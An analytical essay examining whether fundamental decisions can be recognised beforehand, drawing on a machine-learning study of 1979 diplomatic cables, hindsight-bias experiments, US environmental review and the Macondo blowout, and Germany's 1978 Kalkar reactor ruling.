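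Both kinds of error depend strongly on how much routine traffic surrounds the important messages. Risi and colleagues ran the test with different ratios of ordinary to important cables and scored each with F1, which combines the share of picks that are right with the share of important cables found, and equals 1 for a perfect result. The diplomats' marks scored 0.86 with one ordinary cable for every important one, 0.33 with fifty, 0.24 with a hundred and 0.05 on the whole archive. False alarms multiply because even a small error rate produces many mistakes across nearly two million cables. Missed cases rise too, because limiting false alarms requires a higher threshold, which excludes some of the cables that historians later chose.

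The researchers concluded that Danto was "substantively correct". That is a reasonable conclusion about whether people can recognise history as it happens, but the department with forty matters only needs to do better than random choice by a worthwhile margin. A random sample of 200 cables from 1979 would have contained, on average, about 0.1 cables that historians chose. The simulated chronicler found 27, more than 250 times as many, and the diplomats' marks did about 40 times better than chance. The hindsight charge is therefore wrong if it means that nothing useful is visible beforehand. However, these results give much less support to the hope of catching nearly all the important cases.

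Most of the errors in predictions based on the diplomats' marks came from treating secrecy and urgency as signs of importance. Almost all of the 25 highest-scoring false alarms were classified secret, and the top two reported sensitive contacts with foreign leaders. Matthew Connelly, the historian on the team, told Scientific American that he saw such errors as "a kind of narcissism of the present". The simulated chronicler's rankings depended more on subject matter. It ranked a cable headed "Passing the Torch: Saddam Is Solidly In Charge" in the top 0.03 per cent, although it had no urgency mark and had gone to a long list of recipients.

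The two methods also found mostly different cables, with only three of the 17 correct picks from the marks appearing among the simulated chronicler's 27. Someone who used both lists would have found 41 of the 168 cables, but would have had to read 938. A department that can choose its own signs would probably do better to combine different kinds than to refine one.

The model missed a cable about a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people, which shows how hard the remaining cases may be. The cable was unclassified and labeled administrative, and the volumes for those years contain no others like it for the model to learn from. The simulated chronicler gave it the second-lowest score of any cable that historians chose. Scholars now read it as part of the history of gay rights, which few diplomatic historians in 1979 would have thought to look for in personnel files. Darwin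 had similar trouble in the Welsh valley, and better forecasting of wars and treaties would not have helped in either case.

The researchers suggest using a model of this kind as an "artificial archivist" that picks out cables for people to read. They think it might find more than 80 per cent of the historians' choices if it were tuned to miss fewer of them, but with many more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how burdensome a false alarm is, which is also the main question about environmental review.

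### How far cables stand in for decisions

A cable is seldom a decision in itself, and one treaty negotiation may produce dozens of cables, of which the historians print two or three. Any others that the simulated chronicler picks count as false alarms. Risi and colleagues checked all 173 of its false alarms and found that 83 concerned the same subjects as its correct picks. Counting those 83 as correct would raise its F1 score from 0.14 to 0.24. More than half of its 200 picks would then be right, though it would still miss most of what the historians chose.

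The diplomats' marks are also weak evidence of what they thought would matter later. Diplomats used "Cherokee" to show clerks who had to see a message. A cable about tomorrow's meeting with a foreign minister might need to reach the secretary of state tonight but be worthless by the weekend, and the diplomat who marked it would probably have agreed. The marks' poor results therefore show that urgency is a bad guide to lasting importance, but they provide little evidence of how well the same diplomats would have done if asked which cables would matter in thirty years.

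The simulated chronicler, however, learned from choices that historians made decades later about 1973 to 1978. A real observer at the start of 1979 would have had to learn from older volumes about older events, and might have done worse.

The editors' selection is only one measure of importance, and they did not read all the cables themselves. *Mining Events with Declassified Diplomatic Documents* (2017) searched the same archive for sudden bursts of traffic on a subject. The second-largest burst came from the way diplomats used a label for transport. Others matched famous events, and a few pointed to episodes that historians have barely studied, such as a 1975 debate at the United Nations over the command of foreign troops in South Korea. Some of the false alarms in the 1979 test may be cases that the historians missed.

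Importance to historians also differs from what Etzioni meant by a fundamental decision. A report on Saddam Hussein's rise documents important events but sets no direction for American policy. A cable that fixed the terms of an aid programme might have governed hundreds of later choices without ever interesting an editor.

The archive is also incomplete. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016) reports that the missing cables tend to be more highly classified and often involve the most senior officials. The database has almost nothing from 1 to 15 December 1975, the fortnight in which Indonesia invaded East Timor. The test may therefore lack some of the cables for which diplomats' marks best matched later importance.

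Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the cable study. A current language model would interpret the cables far better than a list of 500 topics could, but its training data includes later histories, so it could draw on them to identify what mattered in 1979. Some researchers now avoid this problem by training models only on text from before a fixed date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several such models, including Ranke-4B, whose cutoffs range from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT, which has yearly versions from 1999 to 2024. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes another, TypewriterLM. Its developers used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 to test whether it could recall those before its cutoff and how much probability it assigned to descriptions of later ones.

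But an improbable event may not be important. To a model trained only on text up to 1913, a dance craze of the 1960s would be about as unexpected as the Moon landing. A fair successor to the cable study would have such a model rank the telegrams of 1912 by how much historians would later want them. Even that might not work well, since a model trained on the past may still struggle to speak from any specific vantage point, as the benchmark paper *Chronologic* (2026) warns.

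### How an outcome changes the evidence

The marks on the cables at least date from the 1970s, so they were made without hindsight. Someone who looks back at a famous decision and asks whether its importance was obvious already knows what happened next, and that knowledge can bias her answer.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect in a 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). He gave students in Israel a short passage about the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some students received only the passage. Others also read a final sentence that presented one outcome as true, though for most of them it was false.

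Students who did not know the result gave a British victory over the Gurkhas a 33.8 per cent chance, compared with 57.2 per cent among those who believed that the British had won. False reports also raised estimates. Students who thought the Gurkhas had won put the chance of that outcome at 38.4 per cent, up from 21.3 per cent among those who did not know the result. Fischhoff ran 24 such comparisons, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two cases from psychotherapy. Students rated the reported outcome as more likely in every comparison, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

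For sorting decisions, his second question is more useful than those figures on how likely an outcome was. He asked the students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each fact in the passage had been. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who were given no outcome rated it 4.28, and those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78. Both groups had read the same sentence, but it seemed more important to the students who thought they knew the outcome.

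Asking people to ignore an outcome they know does not help much. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they had not known it, and the average shift was still 9.2 points. When he asked others to guess what students who had not been told the outcome had answered, the average shift was 8.7 points.

The open-science group FORRT lists one successful replication of this work and two failures in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. In the successful one, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen, Kwan and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a shift of 0.6 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. The bias is probably real, but the mixed results are a reason not to treat 10.8 points as a fixed correction.

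Anyone who now calls NSC-68 or the Moon decision plainly fundamental is therefore likely to overestimate how obvious that was at the time. Documents written then, such as Kennedy's speech to Congress, are better evidence than a modern reader's feeling that everyone must have known.

As a stricter remedy, David Gill, Marc Trachtenberg and colleagues propose in *Predicting the Past* (2025) that historians write down what they expect unopened archives to contain, with their reasons and degree of confidence, and check these predictions once the archives open. A department could likewise record the label for each of its forty matters when it assigned it, along with the reasons. Someone could then work out later how often the labels had been right without relying on anyone's memory.

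### An urn with two balls

It is sometimes possible to know how much a decision will matter without knowing where it will lead, as an example from probability shows. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. The final mixture can't be usefully predicted at the start, because every share of red is equally likely.

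The importance of each draw, however, is known exactly. Before draw n, the urn holds n + 1 balls, R of them red. Drawing red makes the share of red (R + 1)/(n + 2), and drawing blue makes it R/(n + 2), a difference of 1/(n + 2). The chance of drawing red always equals the current share of red, so later draws don't change the share on average. The expected final share therefore also differs by 1/(n + 2).

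The colour of the first draw therefore shifts the expected final share by a third, from 1/3 to 2/3. The hundredth draw shifts it by 1/102, or about 1 per cent. If a department's forty matters worked like forty draws, it could decide before the first draw that it should study the first three, which shift the expected share by 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, against 1/42 for the last. A red first draw leads to a red majority only three times in four, but no later draw matters as much.

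Some real decisions are like this. The engineers of an early railway choose the distance between the rails, and later builders copy it so that their trains can run on both lines. The first court to interpret a new statute may influence many later rulings. Duncan Watts, one of the researchers on the cable study, had earlier helped run an artificial music market in which listeners could see what others had downloaded. Popular songs became more popular, but it was hard to predict which songs would become popular. In such cases an official can say that an early choice deserves a broad look even if she cannot predict how it will turn out.

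Many other decisions do not fit the urn model. When an office rules on ten thousand passport applications, one approval does not make the next more likely, and the first application matters no more than the last. Outside events can also matter more than earlier decisions, as the invasion of South Korea did for NSC-68. A late decision can outweigh all the earlier ones. A declaration of war may come after a hundred diplomatic notes, and a department that looked only at the order of its decisions would study the first note closely and approve the declaration with little scrutiny.

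The official also has to know that a series has begun. The railway engineers could see that other lines would follow theirs. The diplomat who sent the cable about hiring gay people probably saw it as just another personnel question, because most of the decisions that would make it interesting to historians were still years away.

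## Environmental review in the United States

American officials have had to sort their decisions in advance since 1970. The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on 1 January of that year, requires a federal agency to write a detailed statement of effects and alternatives before it takes a major action "significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". Officials therefore have to judge whether the effects will be significant before anyone has studied them. Etzioni discussed these impact statements in *Social Problems* (1976).

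The Act sorts decisions by their effect on the environment, whereas Etzioni sorted them by their effect on later decisions. The two criteria can give different results, since a single dam may flood a valley without setting a direction for any other dam. But officials have much the same difficulty judging in advance which kind of decision they face, and agencies have dealt with it for more than fifty years.

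### Three levels of review

The lightest level of review is the categorical exclusion. An agency lists kinds of action that normally have no significant effect, such as routine maintenance, and invites public comment on the list. When a listed action comes up later, an official only has to check for "extraordinary circumstances", such as an endangered species on the site. If she doesn't know whether an action will have significant effects, she prepares an environmental assessment, a shorter study that ends in either a finding of no significant impact or a decision to prepare a full environmental impact statement. If she expects significant effects, the agency writes the full statement, publishes a draft, answers comments and records its decision.

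Almost all reviews stop at the lightest level, the exclusion. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the Act, estimated that about 95 per cent of reviews were exclusions, under 5 per cent were assessments and under 1 per cent were full statements. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported this estimate in 2014. The estimate was rough because agencies do not routinely count exclusions or assessments. The Energy Department paid contractors a median of $1.4 million per full statement between 2003 and 2012, according to Government Executive's *It's Hard to Know How Much Agencies Are Spending on Environmental Impact* (2014).

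Categorical exclusions put Dror's idea of deciding how to decide into practice, and so partly answer the objection that it leads to an infinite regress. An official who cannot classify a decision can assign it to the middle level of review, the environmental assessment. Since 2023 the National Environmental Policy Act has allowed officials to choose the level using any reliable data. They must commission new research only if it is essential and the cost and delay are reasonable.

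For most of the Act's history, officials judged significance by regulations that the council issued in 1978. These required them to consider an effect's context, meaning whether it mattered to a locality, a region or the whole country, and its intensity, which they assessed using ten factors. These included danger to public health, closeness to historic sites or wetlands, harm to endangered species and the degree of controversy. Another was whether the action might set a precedent or represent "a decision in principle about a future consideration", which is very close to Etzioni's idea of a fundamental decision. Highly uncertain or unknown risks also counted towards significance, so an official could not dismiss a risk because she knew little about it. The regulations gave no weights or cutoffs, so two careful officials could reach different answers from the same list.

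### The Macondo well

In 2009 the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, categorically excluded BP's exploration plan for the Macondo well from further environmental review. The well blew out on 20 April 2010, while BP was drilling it in nearly 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed eleven people, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies* (2010) recounts that the agency had started with much broader reviews. In April 2007 it finished two full impact statements, one on the national five-year leasing programme and one on a group of lease sales in the Gulf. That October it assessed the sale that included BP's block and found no new significant effects. It applied an exclusion to BP's plan in March 2009 and to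 a revised plan in April. It also excluded four drilling permits, approving the last on the day BP applied, five days before the blowout.

In theory, this is close to mixed scanning, with a wide survey of the programme followed by quick decisions within it. One exploratory well was an incremental decision by Etzioni's definition, but under the Act's test it was a significant one that was missed.

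An official sorting the plan in 2009 could have known a good deal about the danger, much of it from her own agency's files. An assessment from 2000 had described deepwater blowouts, estimated that stopping one could take up to 120 days, and recommended more research on where the oil would go. The agency had decided none of this research was critical enough to delay drilling. One of the 2007 statements called large spills "low-probability events", but estimated a 69 to 86 per cent chance of at least one spill of 1,000 barrels or more in the central Gulf over forty years. The agency knew about Ixtoc I, a Mexican well that had leaked for nine months from 1979, but left it out of the probability analysis because it was outside American waters.

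BP's plan gave a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day. The 2007 statements had considered spills of more than 1,000 and more than 10,000 barrels. Another office in the same agency compared BP's figure with the company's clean-up plan, but the environmental reviewers relied on the earlier statements and did not analyze a spill at this site. Legal Planet's *New NEPA procedures for offshore drilling* (2010), a commentary on the council's report, called the spill analysis in those earlier stages cursory and over-optimistic.

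The exclusion dated from the 1980s. It did not apply to facilities in "relatively untested deepwater" or to those using new or unusual technology, so an official had grounds for refusing it, although nobody had defined "relatively untested". The law gave the agency thirty days to decide on an exploration plan, which was too short to prepare a full environmental impact statement.

None of this would have told her that the Macondo well would fail. The assessment from 2000 reported seven blowouts for every 1,000 wells begun, and one of the 2007 statements put the share of blowouts that released oil or drilling fluid at 21 per cent, which implies one spill of any size for about every 680 wells. An official who thought a disaster at this well very unlikely was right. But the good record in deep water was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. Companies had drilled roughly 3,700 deepwater wells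 in the Gulf without a catastrophe, and by a standard rule of thumb in statistics, *n* trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 3/*n*, or about 1 in 1,200 here. A risk of that size is easy to dismiss for one plan but alarming for a programme that drills thousands of wells.

The more important missed case was probably the move into deep water as a whole. Companies had drilled at least 330 deepwater wells by 1986, when the agency established the exclusion, and 3,754 by 2010. Officials approved the wells one at a time, and the government did not choose deepwater drilling in any single approval. The agency could have used the 2000 assessment to reconsider the exclusion but did not.

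It is much less certain that a full review would have prevented the blowout. Investigators traced it to a failed cement job and a misread pressure test, both in the well's last days, and an impact statement written a year earlier is unlikely to have covered either. A full review might have made BP and the government prepare to cap a well at that depth. After the council's report, the agency's successor said it expected to prepare assessments for deepwater exploration plans, and it began to review the old exclusions. However, in an undated notice about that review, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) still describes the exclusions from the 1980s as its existing ones.

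### Splitting a project

An official can miss a case by accident, but an agency or developer can also cause her to miss one by cutting a project into pieces. Suppose a state wants a sixty-mile highway through a forest. It could propose twelve five-mile roads and obtain a correct finding of no significant impact for each, without anyone reviewing the highway as a whole.

The 1978 regulations barred agencies from avoiding a finding of significance by breaking an action into "small component parts", and required them to study connected actions together. Two actions were connected if one automatically triggered the other, if one could not go ahead without the other, or if both were parts of a larger action and depended on it for their justification.

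Courts enforced the rule. In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the Forest Service had assessed a planned logging road in an Idaho forest separately from the timber sales it was meant to serve. A federal appeals court required a single review, because the road was needed to remove the timber and would not have been built for any other reason. In *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. FERC* (2014), another appeals court faulted the federal energy regulator for reviewing one upgrade to a gas pipeline without considering three others on the same line.

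Judges often ask whether a piece of a project has "independent utility", meaning whether anyone would build it if the rest were never built. An official can usually answer this in advance from budgets and engineering plans. The question is a practical test for the dependence between decisions that Etzioni's definition relies on.

The independent utility test works less well when every piece is useful by itself, as with each well in the Gulf or each house on a flood plain. For these cases the regulations required agencies to consider cumulative effects, and an agency could exclude a kind of action only if its effects were insignificant both individually and in total. But someone has to keep track of the total, and an official handling the 3,000th well has little reason to do so.

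### The law since 2023

Most of the 1978 rules are now gone. Congress began the changes in June 2023, when it amended the National Environmental Policy Act through the Fiscal Responsibility Act, a law about the federal debt limit. The amendments wrote the three levels of review into the statute, limited the study of effects to "reasonably foreseeable" ones, and let agencies use each other's exclusions. They also set limits of one year and 75 pages for an assessment, and two years and 150 pages for most full statements. Congress sometimes writes exclusions into law itself instead of leaving them to agencies. *Legislative Categorical Exclusions Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes this practice.

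In February 2025, following an order from President Trump, the Council on Environmental Quality announced that it was withdrawing its regulations, including the rule against splitting, effective that April. Each agency now sorts its decisions under the statute and its own procedures, which many agencies rewrote during 2025.

The Supreme Court made a further change in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The federal railway regulator had written a full impact statement on the line, but a lower court faulted it for not studying the extra drilling and refining the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. It held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, and that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable choices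 about how broad its review should be.

Building a railway into an oilfield is a fundamental decision in Etzioni's sense, because it sets the context for many later decisions about wells. An agency reviewing the railway may now leave those later decisions out of its study. The Court had a practical reason for allowing this, since the railway regulator has no power over drilling and other authorities will rule on the wells. But those authorities will decide after the railway is built, and if they review one well at a time, each may consider only a small step.

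Congress passed another bill in autumn 2026. Jones (2026), in *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle*, reports critics' warnings that its shorter timelines and narrower access to the courts could reduce scrutiny of environmental harm. The House approved the bill by 249 votes to 176 on 1 December and sent it to President Trump, according to EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026). A tight deadline affects whether officials require a full environmental impact statement as well as how they study a project, as the thirty-day limit did at Macondo, because officials without time to prepare a full statement have a reason to decide that the project doesn't need one.

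### How well full statements predict

Even when a decision is sorted correctly, a full review helps only if it finds something useful. The political scientist Paul Culhane tested this by comparing the forecasts in impact statements with what later happened. His account appears in Environment Canada's conference proceedings, *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987).

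Federal agencies wrote 10,475 statements in the Act's first decade. Culhane drew a random sample of 150 from 1974 to 1978, then chose 29 projects for fieldwork, including dams, highways, housing estates and nuclear plants. His team found 1,105 forecasts in these 29 statements, and fewer than a quarter included any numbers. The team used official records and 120 interviews to check 239 of the predicted effects.

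Only 65 of the 239 outcomes were clearly close to the forecast. Another 64 were consistent with forecasts so vague that they were hard to contradict. One statement, for example, said that local schools had "sufficient capacity" for the children from a new housing development, which would have been true whether enrolment fell or doubled. In 35 cases the effect went in the predicted direction but was noticeably larger or smaller than expected. Most of the rest were unclear or complicated in other ways, and 15 flatly contradicted the forecast. A statement on a Virginia housing estate near a firing range, for example, said there was "no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range", but in April 1983 a few dozen stray bullets hit houses and gardens there.

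The interviews turned up only three effects that the statements had not forecast at all, and only one was harmful. Agencies generally kept their promises to reduce harm, and forecasts about those promises averaged 3.28 on a four-point scale of accuracy. Forecasts about controversial effects averaged 2.29, the lowest of any group, even though controversy was one of the reasons for ordering a full statement.

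A later British audit was more favourable. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, examined 865 predictions for 28 projects. They could check 488 and judged 383 of those, or 79 per cent, accurate or nearly so. This figure is hard to compare with Culhane's, because they excluded the predictions they could not check, while he included many vague ones in his total.

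Both audits covered projects that had already received a detailed study. They did not cover the decisions that agencies excluded from detailed study, where the missed cases would be. Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) draws on a public collection of 120,000 review documents that includes records of exclusions, but agencies wrote those records before anyone knew what the actions would do.

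### What an imperfect screen is worth

Suppose an agency faces 1,000 decisions, of which 10 are fundamental. A cheap screen flags 8 of those 10 and 99 of the other 990. Only 8 of the 107 flagged decisions (7.5 per cent) are then fundamental, compared with 2 of the 893 unflagged ones (0.2 per cent).

A screen that is wrong about more than nine of every ten decisions it flags can still be useful, depending on the costs. Suppose a full review costs 1 and averts a loss of 50 if the decision is fundamental, but nothing otherwise. If *p* is the chance that a decision is fundamental, a review averts an average loss of 50*p*, so it is worth its cost when 50*p* is more than 1, or *p* is above 2 per cent. This is true of every decision the screen flags and none of the others.

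Reviewing the 107 flagged decisions costs 107 and averts losses of 400, for a net gain of 293. Reviewing all 1,000 would cost 1,000 and avert only 500. Without a screen, the agency would do best to review nothing, since a decision picked at random has only a 1 per cent chance of being fundamental. The screen is therefore worth 293, and using it is worthwhile as long as screening a decision costs less than 29 per cent as much as reviewing it. The regress objection rests on the assumption that screening must cost as much as a full review.

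The best policy changes with the size of the loss that a review averts:

| Loss averted per fundamental decision | Net gain from reviewing flagged decisions | Net gain from reviewing all | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −27 | −900 | Review none |
| 50 | 293 | −500 | Review flagged decisions |
| 500 | 3,893 | 4,000 | Review all |

With these error rates, the screen helps only if the loss that a review would avert is between about 13 and 447 times the cost of the review. If the loss is smaller, even a flagged decision is not worth reviewing, and if it is larger, the agency does better to review every decision.

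Whether a full review of flagged decisions is worthwhile also depends on the screen's error rates. If the loss is 50 and the screen catches 8 fundamental decisions, full review is worthwhile with up to 391 false alarms. If the number of false alarms stays at 99, the screen must catch at least 3 of the 10 fundamental decisions, because with only 2 the chance that a flagged decision is fundamental drops to 1.98 per cent. The rarity of fundamental decisions matters as well. If only 1 decision in 1,000 were fundamental, a screen with the same error rates would flag about 101 decisions, of which fewer than 1 per cent would be fundamental on average. None of the flagged decisions would then be worth a full review.

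The "loss averted" also has to account for reviews that fail to prevent a disaster. If a full review prevents one such disaster in five, a loss of 50 counts as only 10, which in the table changes the answer from reviewing the flagged decisions to reviewing none. Culhane's results are a reason to expect some discount, but they do not establish its size.

Macondo shows how uncertain these inputs can be. BP has put its total cost from the disaster at about $65 billion, some 46,000 times the median cost of a full statement. If one deepwater well in 3,750 ends that way, writing a statement for every well would pay for itself by preventing about 8 per cent of such disasters. But an official in 2009 did not have BP's figure. The best-known American precedent, the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill of 1989, cost Exxon about $4.3 billion. With a loss of that size and the same odds, the statements would cost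 more than they saved even if they prevented every blowout. Neither calculation includes all the damage to wildlife and livelihoods, or the cost of delaying thousands of wells.

An agency can learn how many of the decisions it flags are false alarms by following them up. Missed cases are much harder to count, because they are among the decisions that nobody studied. To count them, the agency would have to fully review a random sample of the decisions it excluded. If 0.2 per cent of the excluded decisions were fundamental, as in the example, a sample of 500 would contain about one on average, and roughly a third of samples that size would contain none.

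## The Kalkar reactor judgment of 1978

In 1978 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had to rule on how important a new kind of nuclear reactor was before anyone knew how well it would work. A consortium was building the reactor, a fast breeder, near Kalkar on the lower Rhine, and a local farmer had sued to stop it. At issue was whether parliament itself had to approve breeders or officials could do so under an existing law. That depended on whether the matter was "essential", a word the judges had to apply in advance, much as American officials do with "significant".

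### The licence and the lawsuit

A fast breeder turns uranium-238, which ordinary reactors leave mostly unused, into plutonium, and it can produce more fuel than it consumes. But plutonium can also be used in bombs, and the liquid sodium that cools the reactor burns in air. The German project began in 1960 at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre, where planners expected breeders to eventually replace existing reactors. *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte* (Marth, 1992) is an insider's history of the project.

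The licensing authorities granted the first partial construction permit on 18 December 1972. They relied on section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1959, which requires anyone who builds or runs a nuclear installation to have a licence and to take every precaution that current science and technology make necessary. A court in Düsseldorf dismissed the farmer's case in October 1973. He appealed, and in August 1977 the higher administrative court in Münster suspended the case and asked the Constitutional Court whether section 7 was valid.

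The Münster judges thought section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act was unconstitutional insofar as it allowed breeder reactors. According to an abstract of their referral, *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978), they thought it violated the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law. They feared that the industrial use of breeders would endanger personal freedom as well as safety, and they wanted parliament to set more specific criteria for such reactors.

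The referral left the legal status of the half-built plant uncertain. The federal cabinet began to consider amending the Act to list the permitted reactor types and restrict breeders, according to *Drucksache 8/1940*, the government's written answer to members of the Bundestag.

### What parliament has to decide itself

German officials had traditionally needed a statute only when they interfered with someone's freedom or property. In the 1970s the Constitutional Court extended this rule into the essentialness doctrine, which requires Parliament to make the essential decisions itself, by statute, rather than leave them to a ministry. In December 1977, for example, the court held that legislators had to decide whether schools should introduce sex education.

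The judges did not think that parliament had to make every important decision. *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), an abridged English translation of the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment, points out that the constitution lets the chancellor set general policy and the president dissolve parliament in some circumstances. To decide whether a matter needs a statute, a court has to consider its subject and how strongly the planned rules would affect people, especially their basic rights. The same considerations determine how much the statute can leave to officials.

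By this test, the decision to allow nuclear energy at all was "fundamental and essential". The judges cited its far-reaching effects on citizens' freedom and equality, its effects on their general living conditions, and the kind and intensity of regulation that nuclear energy would need. They said the same of the rules for licensing nuclear plants.

The farmer still lost at this stage, because the court unanimously upheld section 7 on 8 August 1978. It held that parliament had already made the fundamental decision by passing the Act, which also covered breeder reactors, and had set the conditions for a licence precisely enough. Officials could therefore license the Kalkar reactor without a new statute.

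The court did not regard building and running the reactor as a fundamental decision about breeders. The reactor was a prototype and would not commit Germany to using breeders on an industrial scale. It would help parliament prepare to decide whether to do so, a decision the judges did not expect before the 1990s. The court's description of the prototype closely fits Etzioni's definition of incremental decisions, which includes those that prepare for a fundamental one.

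### Knowing the stakes without knowing the result

The judges admitted that "only the future will show" whether choosing breeder technology would do good or harm. They left that judgement to parliament and the government, because no legal criteria existed for it. They also declined to take evidence on the Münster court's fears, which mostly concerned very general political developments.

In return, the judges placed two duties on the politicians. While reasonable doubts remained, every branch of the state had to make every effort to recognise dangers in time and counter them. If unforeseen developments called the original policy into question, the constitution might oblige parliament to re-examine it. The environment ministry (BMUV) still quotes the first duty on its web page *Constitution and Laws*.

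Section 7's wording offered another way to cope with uncertainty. Parliament tied licences to current scientific knowledge, the most demanding of three possible standards. It could have used "generally recognized technical rules", which officials can establish by finding out what most practising engineers accept, but those rules lag behind new technology. It could also have used the state of the art, which keeps up better but is harder to prove in court. The judges thought that a fixed list of safety rules would protect people less well, since officials could not tighten it as they learned more.

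The worse an accident would be, the lower its accepted probability had to be, but that probability did not have to be zero. In a headnote to the full judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court (1978) added that demanding complete certainty would misjudge the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost any licence for a technology. Everyone had to bear whatever risk remained beyond the limits of practical reason.

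The judgment is a good reply to the hindsight charge, that only later events make a decision fundamental. The judges called the use of nuclear energy fundamental while admitting that they did not know how breeder reactors would turn out. As with the first draw from the urn, people can know the stakes before they know the result. A member of parliament in 1959 could have known that a reactor accident might harm thousands of people, that the waste would outlast him, and that the state would need new powers to inspect and guard the plants. All this was true whether or not nuclear power succeeded.

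The reply works less well for breeders. The Münster judges worried about what several decades of reliance on plutonium would do to a free society. Whether that reliance would threaten freedom was itself a matter of prediction, and the Constitutional Court left the question open. The court could do so only because it regarded the Kalkar reactor as a limited experiment.

The doctrine also differs from mixed scanning in what it requires once a decision has been classified. Etzioni wanted decision-makers to survey the main alternatives before a fundamental decision. The essentialness doctrine determines who has to decide, and the judges did not find it unconstitutional that parliament had not yet examined breeder technology or its consequences, such as the waste. A country could therefore follow the doctrine and still make an essential decision without considering any alternatives.

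### Is the essential whatever the court calls essential?

German lawyers joke that "essential" means whatever the Constitutional Court considers essential. The complaint behind the joke is a legal version of the circularity charge. Legislators must settle essential matters themselves, but they find out which matters are essential only when the court rules.

In 2015 the Bundestag's own research service described the scope of the doctrine as an unsolved legal problem, and in 2019 it stated that no clear criteria exist for telling which decisions are essential. In the Kalkar case, the federal government argued that the Münster court had stretched the doctrine too far.

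The usual defence is that essentialness is a matter of degree. The research service describes a sliding formula that demands more of parliament for more important matters. The formula needs no sharp line between essential and inessential matters, just as a department with time for three studies can choose them from a ranking. But someone still has to judge how important each matter is, so the defence works only if people can judge this without waiting for the court.

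Lawyers can often tell in advance which of two decisions is more fundamental by checking which rights each affects and how deeply. Sex education affects parents' right to bring up their children and the children's privacy. A reform of German spelling affects hardly anyone's rights, and in 1998 the Constitutional Court held that schools could teach the new spelling without a special statute. Most lawyers would probably have ranked sex education above spelling before the court ruled on either. It was harder to predict whether the spelling reform needed a statute, and some lower courts had ruled in 1997 that it did.

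In the Kalkar case, too, the two courts agreed that nuclear energy was a matter for parliament, but they disagreed about whether breeder reactors were different enough to need a separate decision. Under the criteria, the answer to the broad question was clear, but the answer to the narrower one, which mattered to the farmer, was much less certain.

The joke is true of any legal term on which one court has the last word, and it doesn't show that the judges have no basis for their decisions. It is stronger as a complaint about timing. Legislators have to guess in advance, and if they wrongly leave an essential matter to a ministry, a court may strike down the ministry's rules years later. Cautious legislators can guard against this by putting too much into statutes, which is the German equivalent of a false alarm.

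### A finished reactor that never ran

The court announced its reasons on 8 December 1978, and the Bundestag debated energy policy six days later. *Plenarprotokoll 8/125* (1978) lists an opposition motion on Kalkar and rival motions for a commission of inquiry. According to Marth, six members of the FDP, the smaller governing party, intended to vote against continuing construction and agreed to abstain only after three of the party's ministers threatened to resign. The Bundestag let construction continue but required a second vote before the reactor could start, although the court had just said that parliament could leave that decision to officials.

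The commission of inquiry, made up of seven members of parliament and eight experts, did something close to Etzioni's broad survey. In 1980 it set out four possible energy policies, two of them without nuclear power, and recommended delaying the choice between them. A new commission took over in 1981 and concentrated on whether to start the Kalkar reactor.

The inquiry had asked for a study of the worst conceivable accident. The Karlsruhe centre, which was hardly neutral because it had founded the breeder project, carried out the study and concluded that an explosion beyond what the plant could withstand was practically impossible. The inquiry also wanted supporters and critics of breeders to compare the reactor's risks with those of an ordinary one. The supporters found that a severe accident at Kalkar would do much less long-term damage to people's health than one at an ordinary reactor,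 while the critics found that it would do more and contaminate a much larger area. Marth, who worked at Karlsruhe, dismisses the critics' assumptions as extreme and partly arbitrary. Eleven of the sixteen commission members recommended starting the reactor, and the Bundestag dropped its condition on 3 December 1982.

The builders finished in May 1985, when they filled the cooling circuits with sodium. By then, the Social Democrats, who had led the federal government for most of the construction, were turning against the reactor. That month they won an absolute majority in North Rhine-Westphalia, the state responsible for the remaining permits. One of their leaders there had approved about a dozen earlier permits as a minister, but now opposed starting the plant.

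The state issued its last permit that October. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, its economics minister announced that he could no longer give the favourable overall assessment that every permit required. He cited similarities with the Chernobyl reactor, doubts about the accident studies and faults found during testing. In 1988 the federal government ordered the state to follow the federal view of the case, and the Constitutional Court upheld that order in 1990, but the state still issued no further permit. In March 1991 the federal research minister, three electricity companies and the manufacturer, Siemens, agreed to stop funding the reactor, whose site is now an amusement park.

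The expected cost rose from 1.5 billion marks at the start of construction to 6.5 billion by 1983. From 1988 the partners also paid 105 million marks a year to maintain the idle plant, which brought the total to about 7 billion marks (about 3.5 billion euros).

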